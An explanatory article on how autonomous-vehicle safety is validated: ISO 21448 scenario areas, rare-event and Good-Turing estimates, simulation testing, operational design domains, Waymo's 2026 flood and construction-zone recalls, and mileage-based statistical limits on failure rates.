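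Developers must make area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) small enough. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that when a simulation exposes a new failure, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 because engineers now know about it. It moves to area 1 once they have changed the system and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

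Developers can keep shrinking area 3 this way, but they can't show that it is empty. A long search that finds no failures may mean that none are left, or that the search missed some. To rule out the second possibility, developers would have to test every scenario or prove that the system behaves correctly in all of them. A proof would need a complete specification of things like "pedestrian", which nobody has. Retraining or a new kind of vehicle on the road can also add failures to area 3.

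ISO 21448 allows some unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) to remain. Developers must show that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets a criterion they set beforehand, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The standard's example for automatic emergency braking is that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To examine unknown scenarios, the standard recommends methods that include exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period.

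Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. A subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Continental funded their work. A supplier would presumably welcome shorter tests, so a different conclusion would have suited it better.

### Rare events and the heavy tail

Road testing finds common problems quickly, but how much it helps with rare ones depends on how many different kinds there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two hypothetical fleets. Each fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and drives a billion test miles.

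| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises once engineers have fixed every kind seen | extremely long | 1.01 million miles |

If a fleet meets about 1,000 surprises of 100 different kinds, each kind turns up about ten times, and the engineers can fix nearly all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise is new. The engineers fix about 1,000 problems, and the fleet still meets surprises almost as often as before.

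If one kind of surprise occurs at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of never meeting it in m miles is e^(−λm). For the fleet with 100 kinds, λm is 10, so the chance of missing a given kind is about 0.005%. For the fleet with 100,000 kinds, λm is 0.01, so the chance is 99%.

A distribution has a heavy tail when it includes so many different rare events that together they matter. In the *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that if driving has such a tail, developers may never reach acceptable safety just by test driving and fixing the failures they find.

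The argument depends on how many kinds of dangerous surprise there are, which nobody knows. In 2018 Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The real mixture probably includes some common problems and many rare ones. The example of the two fleets also assumes that fixing one kind of problem does nothing for the others. But a model that has learned to avoid a sofa in the road may also avoid a wardrobe it has never seen, so one repair could remove many kinds at once.

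Koopman has since become more pessimistic. In his later essay, he says the industry will probably not solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future and already relies on remote human assistants for the cases it has not solved. He adds that a repair may not work even for the kind of event that prompted it, and cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. News stories like this show that some repairs fail, but not how often.

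### Estimating how much is still unseen

Although developers cannot list the events they have not seen, they can estimate how likely the next event is to be one of them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to do this while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Their estimate is

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events)

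Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 unusual events, and engineers sort them into types. If 400 types occurred exactly once, an estimated 400/10,000 of future unusual events, or one in 25, will be of a type the fleet has not recorded. If an unusual event happens every 1,000 miles, a new type should turn up about every 25,000 miles.

We can see why the formula works by treating each of the 10,000 events as if it had come after the other 9,999. An event would have been a surprise if its type didn't appear among the others. This is true of exactly those events whose type occurred once, so 400 of the 10,000 would have been surprises. The chance that the next event will be a surprise is therefore probably about 4%.

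In symbols, if type i has probability pᵢ and there have been n events, then

expected chance of an unseen type = the sum over all types of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

expected value of the estimate = the sum over all types of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two are almost equal when n is large, and the small difference errs on the side of caution.

The estimate would differ greatly between Koopman's two fleets, although each has met about 1,000 surprises. In the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind would have occurred only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have occurred only once, so the estimate would be 99%. A company could therefore use its own records to find out how heavy its tail is, at least for the roads it already serves.

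One weakness is that the estimate depends on how engineers define a type. If they count light fog and thick fog separately, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise, whereas grouping all bad weather together will lower it, even though the driving data are the same. Another weakness is that a single example may not be enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) partly addresses this by extending the method to conditions that appear in the data fewer than some chosen number of times.

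The estimate also doesn't measure danger, because an unseen type may be a harmless parade float or a fallen power line. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address this by counting only failures. Developers who check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough can also be misled by luck. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that, with a chosen level of confidence, holds at every check, so the developer can stop at any time.

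In a trial on records of AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 types, the method took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. A carmaker would want a figure far below 10% and need many more tests to show it.

### What happens to the estimate in a new region

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that events are independent draws from one distribution, and that future events will come from that distribution too. A single snowstorm can break the independence by causing dozens of similar events in one day. Moving to a new region can change the distribution. The 4% in the example applies to the next event on the roads where the fleet collected its data. In Finland the figure could be 5% or 50%, and no one could tell which from the Californian records alone.

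Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where testing and use have different distributions, but only if the developer knows how the two differ and the difference is limited. The developer gives each event a weight:

weight = (how common its conditions are in use) / (how common they were in testing)

Suppose snow accounted for 0.1% of the test fleet's events and will account for 30% in the new region. Each event on snow then gets a weight of 300, and each event on a clear road gets about 0.7. If 5 of the 400 types seen once occurred on snow, the new estimate is (395 × 0.7 + 5 × 300) / 10,000, or about 18%. One more such type on snow would raise it to about 21%. The fleet recorded only ten events on snow, and most of the estimate comes from five of them.

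Even this correction assumes that the few snowy events are typical of snow in the new region. If the test fleet never encountered frozen slush, the weight for slush would involve dividing by zero, and the method couldn't be used. A developer can learn from weather records how often it snows in Oulu, but not how often the car will encounter things that nobody has thought to record.

### Searching for the boundary in simulation

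Waiting for rare events on the road is slow, so engineers also create difficult conditions artificially. The simplest method is to increase one hazard until the system fails. Pettersen and Zhu did this with four object detectors and 100 images in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). They used software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness to each image in steps of 2.5%, from none to the maximum. For each image, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector's output changed, then averaged the results.

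| Detector | Average strength at first failure, over all seven conditions |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 39.6% |

The method took only 11 hours on a desktop computer to test four models on 57,400 artificial images. It also revealed differences that an overall score would not show. YOLOv11s, a newer version of YOLOv5s, did slightly better overall but failed earlier in snow, at 15.1% instead of 19.3%.

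The averages are less useful as safety limits. Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog strength of 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu present the detector as dangerous to rely on above that point. Because 70% is an average, many images caused a failure well before it. For Detectron2 in fog, the standard deviation between images was 25.1 percentage points. If Faster R-CNN's results varied as much and followed a bell curve, about one image in six would cause a failure before the fog reached 45%, and one in forty before it reached about 20%. The percentages are also software settings, so an operator would have to convert them into something measurable, such as visibility in metres, before using them to decide whether a car should drive.

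The artificial weather had faults too. All four detectors' confidence scores fell sharply when the software added the smallest amount of snow, then rose again as it added more. Pettersen and Zhu blame the software, because real snow doesn't become easier to see through as it gets heavier. The darkened images also left out the car's headlights.

In another experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that a student racing team uses to find cones beside a track. Extra training on artificial bad weather raised the average weather strength at which the detectors first failed from 83.9% to 89.6%. In snow, however, the original detector first failed at 72.4%, while every retrained version failed by 69.7%. A map of the original detector's limits would therefore have been wrong for the retrained versions.

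Engineers can save tests by concentrating on the boundary between success and failure. If a detector that fails in some fog also fails in all thicker fog, they can start with 50% fog, try 75% if the detector succeeds or 25% if it fails, and keep halving the range. Six tests are enough to find the limit to within 2.5 percentage points, while a step-by-step search may need 40. Pettersen and Zhu used the slower search because it is unclear whether detectors fail this consistently.

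When several conditions vary, adaptive sampling works in a similar way. Engineers run some widely spaced tests and fit a statistical model that predicts the probability of failure between them. They run the next test where the prediction is close to the tolerated level or very uncertain, update the model, and repeat. This traces a smooth boundary with far fewer tests than a regular grid. But the model assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so it can predict success with little uncertainty in a small pocket of failures surrounded by successes, and the engineers will then test elsewhere.

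Rare-event search is used for failures too uncommon to appear in ordinary simulation. Suppose other drivers cut in sharply enough to cause a crash on one trip in a million. Engineers would need about ten million simulated trips to record ten crashes. Instead, they can make these cut-ins 10,000 times as common and count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. A thousand trips then produce about ten crashes, and the estimate is still one in a million. However, the engineers have to know how often real drivers cut in like this. If drivers in a new place do so five times as often, the true crash rate there will be five times the estimate.

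All these methods find limits only in conditions that someone has chosen to vary and that the simulator can reproduce. Koopman makes the same criticism of simulation and closed test tracks in his 2018 slides: "Only tests things you have thought of!" This is slightly too strong, because a simulator can combine familiar conditions in ways that nobody expected to be dangerous. For example, simulation can reveal that low sun and wet asphalt together hide a cyclist, even if the engineers had worried about each only separately. But it will still miss a problem with yellow coats if every simulated pedestrian wears blue.

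Finding new factors is much harder than testing known ones. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) states that no earlier approach was known to help engineers identify and validate new factors. Software agents that write their own test scenarios may help by suggesting factors that engineers would not have considered. The simulator must still reproduce these factors accurately enough that the car's sensors respond as they would on a real road.

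### Human descriptions of conditions and the network's own limits

The operational design domain (ODD) describes conditions in human terms, such as "daylight, up to moderate rain". Ryan and McDermid's position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* argues that these terms do not match the conditions in which a network is actually reliable. The network receives arrays of numbers and need not group them the way people group weather conditions. In the paper's example, the detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus, although the presence of such art would not take a car outside any ordinary ODD.

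Ryan and McDermid warn that developers who rely too heavily on the human description will miss safety problems and become falsely confident. They think testing more unusual cases and adding more data will at best "plug a few more holes". They propose that developers start with the human ODD, then examine the trained network to find where it is reliable. Developers could then protect the car against the gaps, and retrain only when a gap is serious and they have no better way to deal with it.

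The position paper contains no experiment, but other results support its main claim. The lidar detectors that Yang and Bos tested did better in heavier snow. In Pettersen and Zhu's tests, the two YOLO detectors tolerated about 90% of the maximum darkening but only about 25% of the maximum brightening. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the result still doesn't fit the intuition that darkness is the main danger. A developer who judged conditions by how hard they are for people could put too much effort into the wrong ones.

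The best reply is that people can enforce a description written in human terms. A dispatcher can keep robotaxis in the depot when visibility falls below 200 m, and a police officer can check whether a car was driving in a snowstorm. Neither can use a rule that forbids images with certain patterns of pixel values. Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether their alternative is feasible, partly because someone would have to translate findings from inside the network back into real-world terms. Each retraining could also change those findings.

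The human description is also useful in testing. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines the conditions in an ODD with a list of 21 driving behaviours to generate families of test scenarios. Engineers can then see which combinations they have not tested, which would be hard without a shared vocabulary.

A developer can also make the ODD deliberately smaller than the conditions in which tests went well. Koopman's slides recommend this approach for simple safety checks, which need only a region that is certainly safe, even if it leaves out other safe conditions. This margin protects against a gradual loss of performance, such as when fog slowly thickens. It helps less against the street art, which can appear on a clear day in the middle of the permitted area. The slides apply the method to planning but put question marks beside perception.

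A smaller ODD also reduces the service the operator can offer, because the cars stay off some roads they could have handled. The ODD is also harder to enforce when nobody is driving. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what will deal with a vehicle that leaves its specified environment. At Level 2, a human driver can notice that the snow has become too heavy and take over. At Level 4, the operator may have a clear rule against driving in heavy snow, but the car still has to detect the snow itself when the forecast is wrong.

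## What happened when Waymo's robotaxis met flooded roads and freeway construction zones?

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis drove into floodwater and into closed freeway construction zones, in some cases after Waymo had taken steps to prevent it. Such an incident can happen because the company did not know about a hazard, because the car failed to detect a hazard the company knew about, or because the car detected the hazard and responded badly, and each cause requires a different fix.

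The most detailed records are the recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The reports give exact dates and numbers, but they are Waymo's own account of its mistakes. The recalls did not send cars back to a garage, because Waymo owns all the affected cars and can itself change their software or the places and weather in which they drive.

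| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What happened | Did the car detect the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs into a construction zone | No |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same | No |
| 20 April | San Antonio | 1 | Slowed, then drove into floodwater | Yes |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Unclear |
| Around 21 May | Atlanta | 1 | Drove into a flooded street | Not public |
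| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered a closed construction zone | Not public |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | Not public |
| 18 November | San Francisco | Several | Stopped in flooded streets | Probably |

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics (2026) reported that the incident happened in San Antonio. Waymo described the defect more generally as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

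The car had therefore detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. It probably had room to stop. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 on a wet road, a car needs about 33 m to brake from 40 mph, and this one was already slowing. Waymo did not explain why the fault affected only faster roads. The planning software may have rated a slow crossing as safer than stopping in a fast lane, which is dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it.

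Waymo evidently knew before 20 April that floods were dangerous. Its cars could detect floodwater, and the company said it responded by excluding "additional operating conditions", which suggests it already had some limits for wet weather. But it may not have known that a car would detect deep water on a fast road and still drive into it. That specific situation could have been one of ISO 21448's unknown hazardous scenarios until the car met it. No public document shows whether simulations or earlier drives had already revealed the fault.

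Press accounts disagree about when the recall took place. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to issue it. NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the company's report 1 May, and the version of the report on file is from 6 May. But Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives 30 April as the filing date.

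The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Journalists have rounded this to "more than 3,000", "nearly 4,000" and "over 3,500" (ABC7 News, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). The recall included every Waymo car capable of driving without a human, because they all had the same weakness. The recall report describes only one car entering floodwater, though some newspapers mention several.

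### The interim limits and the Atlanta incident

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep the cars away from fast roads likely to flood. These measures reduced the chance of a car encountering deep water but did not change how it would respond if it did. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the response as a software update, but according to NHTSA's letter, Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy on 11 May.

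Around 21 May another Waymo car drove into a flooded street, this time in Atlanta. Waymo suspended its service there and in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, as SFist (2026) reported.

The hazard was known by then. The Atlanta car may have been on a fast road that Waymo had failed to identify as likely to flood. Any limit based on forecasts and maps has this weakness, because a blocked drain can flood an underpass within minutes. If the car was on a slow street, the limits on faster roads would not have covered it, and the defect was wider than Waymo had described. The available accounts don't give the speed limit or establish whether the car detected the water.

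### Cars that stopped in the water

On 18 November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and this time the problem was that Waymo's cars stopped moving. One stopped in the middle of a flooded pedestrian crossing, forcing other drivers to go around it. Another idled in the road and instructed its passenger to stay inside. Waymo paused the service for one day, starting at about 11 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

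Stopping is usually better for a passenger than driving into deep water. A vehicle that cannot continue safely should reach a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A car that stops in a flooded junction only partly achieves this, because the water may rise and the car may block an ambulance. Stopping before it reaches the water, or turning round, would be better.

Waymo may have made its cars more cautious between April and November. But the April defect concerned only faster roads, so the cars may always have stopped for deep water on slow city streets and simply encountered more of it in San Francisco.

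If Waymo did make the cars more cautious, extra stops were a predictable side effect. As an invented example, suppose a storm leaves 1,000 patches of water on the fleet's routes, 980 of them 10 cm deep and 20 of them 50 cm deep. The software estimates each depth with errors that follow a bell curve, and the car stops if the estimate is above a set limit.

| Typical error of the estimate (standard deviation) | Depth limit | Deep patches entered | Needless stops at shallow patches |
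|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 40 cm | 6 | 65 |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 1 | 302 |
| 10 cm | 30 cm | 0 or 1 | 22 |

Lowering the limit from 40 cm to 20 cm keeps about five cars out of deep water and causes nearly 240 more needless stops. Halving the error in the depth estimate reduces both problems, but this is hard because cameras and lidar detect little below the surface of muddy water. More recordings of floods would help if they contained visible clues to the depth, such as how far the water reached up the wheels of a parked car.

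San Francisco had seen similar stoppages in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights. Driverless cars stopped at the dead lights and in the middle of junctions, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Many cars with the same software can obstruct traffic across a city when they meet dead lights or flooded streets within the same hour.

Waymo stopped service before the next storms. It paused in the Bay Area at 4 a.m. on 23 November because heavy rain and exceptionally high tides were forecast, and gave no date for its return. The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". This was probably its safest response of the year, because it did not rely on the cars to assess the water. But pausing works only for storms that forecasters predict, and it leaves people without the service.

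### Closed ramps in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways for about five months when the first construction-zone incidents occurred. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The cars did not recognise the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

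Any company planning a freeway service expects roadworks, but in these cases the cars failed to detect this known hazard. The road authority had also planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could have used up-to-date closure data to keep its cars away, even if they could not read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time while it improved the fleet's "awareness and response to freeway closures".

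On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area passed between cones and entered lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the car could have detected the closure but responded badly. For example, a planner avoiding a swerving lorry might choose a closed lane because it was empty, giving too little weight to the cones. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

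In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month through a construction zone. He said he saw signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. His account fits Waymo's admission that its cars could drive "at speed" in these zones, though a frightened passenger may misjudge acceleration.

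Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, 12 of them on two days. Because the cars share software, several probably made the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 incidents may involve only a few different road layouts. If Waymo had noticed the first car enter a closure quickly enough, it could have diverted later cars, but Waymo's report doesn't give the time between entries.

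### The June repair

Waymo stopped freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. This recall was separate from the flooding recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

This time Waymo changed the driving software. The new version was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

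The construction-zone recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system. A newer generation was about to enter service in a van called the Ojai, and the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* described it as an attempt to fix the problems with floods and construction zones. Waymo left the newer system out of this recall because those cars could not yet drive on freeways without a human, so its exclusion is not evidence that it handles construction zones better. The flooding recall covered both generations.

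### US 101 and Interstate 280

On 5 November, 19 weeks after Waymo returned to freeways, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame (date from Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo already knew about this hazard and had studied it, recalled the fleet and installed new software to deal with it.

The exact arrangement of cones, signs and traffic could still have been new to the cars. A fix based on the closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area might work at most other closures but fail at one with an unusual layout. Neither Waymo nor the state has said publicly whether the three cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and drove in anyway.

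The repair was incomplete, since cars entered a construction zone again, but the public figures fit a repair that greatly reduced the problem about as well as one that achieved little. In the first six months of freeway service, cars entered construction zones on three known dates, or about one every two months. In the 19 weeks after the repair, there was one such date, on US 101. At the old rate, two would have been typical, but one or none would have occurred by chance more than a third of the time. This calculation ignores any growth in freeway driving and the "other events" that Waymo reported but did not describe.

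The incident on Interstate 280 the next day involved a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol officers held traffic behind their cars while debris was cleared from the road. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo reached the line of stopped cars, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers drove into its path, and it then stayed behind with the other traffic.

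Waymo's June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but the recall report mentions this improvement only for cars that detect a possible construction zone. A traffic break needs no cones or closure signs, so the improvement may never have taken effect on I-280. The car's hesitation doesn't show whether the software classified the patrol cars as police or as slow traffic. If it classified them as police, it had enough information to wait but responded badly. Otherwise, it failed to recognize the traffic break.

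### California closes its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both Waymo's passenger permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The DMV announced the decision on 17 November. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. A spokesman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The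 DMV has not set a timetable.

Waymo also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The freeway restriction was still in force on 23 November, when the company paused its Bay Area service for the storms.

Waymo says that the US 101 incident caused no collision or injury and calls the episodes "largely isolated". A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's cars injure nobody. That record matters for judging the service as a whole, but it is less reassuring about construction zones, because a few entries without a collision are weak evidence of how much danger the cars pose to workers who have been told that the lane is closed.

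### Training data and other possible causes

The cause-of-defect field is blank in both 2026 recall reports, and neither report mentions training data. A gap in that data is a plausible cause, because Waymo's freeway service was new, deep floods are rare, and temporary closures vary from night to night. Other explanations fit some of the incidents at least as well.

One possibility is that the planning software prioritized the wrong things. Waymo had already had this problem with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The company did explain this failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release had changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users. The system then sometimes calculated that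 the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and an older feature meant to prevent such obstruction moved the car forward.

The system had recognised the bus, so more pictures of school buses would probably not have prevented the fault. It was a regression caused by a change elsewhere in the software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The San Antonio car likewise detected the water and drove on, and Waymo admitted that wrong priorities contributed to the May construction-zone incidents. Those priorities could still have come from gaps in the training data. If Waymo's planner learned them from recorded or simulated driving, the data may have included too few examples of cars waiting behind cones. Checking this would require knowing which priorities the software learned and which ones engineers wrote.

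Outdated maps and closure data are a stronger explanation for Phoenix. A car whose map shows a closed ramp as open may plan a route through it and then have to detect the closure itself. Fresh data would prevent many such mistakes without any retraining, but it wouldn't include a flood or traffic break that began a minute ago unless someone reported it quickly. California's new rules allow local emergency officials to declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such a notice could keep cars off a flooded street after the first report, but it would come too late for the first car to arrive.

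Remote assistance may also have played a part. A car may ask for help too late, or staff may misread the scene on a screen. It isn't clear from the recall reports whether any of the cars asked for help before entering a closed lane or a flood. In a citywide storm, there could also be too many requests for staff to answer quickly. To take invented figures, if 200 cars needed help at once and 20 staff each spent three minutes per case, the last car would get its answer after half an hour. Waymo has not said whether the cars in San Francisco were waiting for remote help.

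Distribution shift may have exposed some of these faults without creating them. A rule that makes a car slow down but not stop does little harm in a dry month but becomes dangerous when a storm floods the roads. Ariane 5's new trajectory similarly exposed an old programming fault. A company that blamed every such failure on missing recordings could collect thousands of flood images and still leave the faulty rule in place.

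Waymo should be able to use its own recordings to tell many of these explanations apart. If the software labelled the US 101 closure correctly before the three cars went in, the fault was in planning. If it did not, engineers could check whether the training data had too few similar closures. They could also check what the map showed that night and whether anyone was in contact with the cars. Waymo has not published any of this information.

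## How many miles show that a system is safe, and do they count in a new place?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities, although it also issued two recalls that spring. A long record can show that a common kind of crash has become rarer, but it is much weaker evidence about very rare crashes or conditions in which the cars have hardly driven.

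### What a clean record shows

Suppose a car has the same small chance λ of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then about e^(−λn), as with Koopman's rare surprises.

A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

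e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

When a car has driven n miles without a failure, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on its failure rate. After a million such miles, the limit is three failures per million miles. A car with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the record alone can't show that.

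Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million.

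Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than showing that the rate is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries, partly because real cars will have some crashes during the test.

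In 1993, long before the RAND report, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show very high reliability. If an aircraft system may fail only once in a billion hours, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the RAND report mentions neither 1993 paper although it reaches the same conclusion. He was replying to Koopman, who had called the RAND work dated, but Ladkin saw nothing dated in its questions or calculations.

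Fleets have grown, however. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Six months later, Waymo's figure for the same areas was 262.7 million. At that pace, the fleet drives 275 million miles in about a year and a half.

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the RAND figure, but mileage alone doesn't pass the test, because the calculation also requires no deaths in those miles and assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

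### The same miles in a snowier place

Take a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a failure, of which 100,000 miles were on snow.

| | Miles without a failure | 95% upper limit per mile |
|---|---|---|
| All driving so far | 100,000,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Clear roads | 99,900,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Snow | 100,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the fleet moves to a place where 30% of driving is on snow, the limits combine as follows:

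0.7 × 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.3 × 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 9.0 × 10⁻⁶

This is about 300 times weaker than the limit for the old mix of roads. The figure is illustrative, because adding two separate 95% limits does not give an exact 95% limit for the new mix. A joint calculation gives almost the same answer. It covers all pairs of failure rates that would give the whole clean record at least a 5% chance. The worst pair for the new place puts all the risk on snow, and the result is again 9.0 × 10⁻⁶.

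The car may drive as well on snow as on clear roads, but the record is too short to show it. Under the joint calculation, the fleet would need about 30 million failure-free miles on snow to bring the limit for the new place down to 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. The fleet would not have to repeat its clear-road miles, as long as clear roads in the new place resemble those in the old one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

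The 3/n limit leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it drove, while Bayesian inference includes it. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But a full prior requires an opinion about every possible rate, and after a record with no failures, the estimate can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor had little basis for choosing.

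Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a target rate g, a probability θ that the car already meets it, and a rate so low that no real car could beat it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested, for example that the death rate is no higher than the human rate p.

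After a clean record, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the probability θ exactly at the target, although the car might be better than that. It puts the rest just above p, because a car that is barely unacceptable is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For rates this small, Bayes' rule then gives

odds that the claim is true ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − g)n)

Suppose the target is a hundredth of the human death rate and an assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets it. To reach 95% confidence, the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

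Much therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, from the history of similar systems, and above all from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. That seems reasonable for the subsystem, but such confidence is much harder to justify for a learned driver when nobody has determined which conditions make it fail. A safety subsystem also helps only if it detects the driver's mistake.

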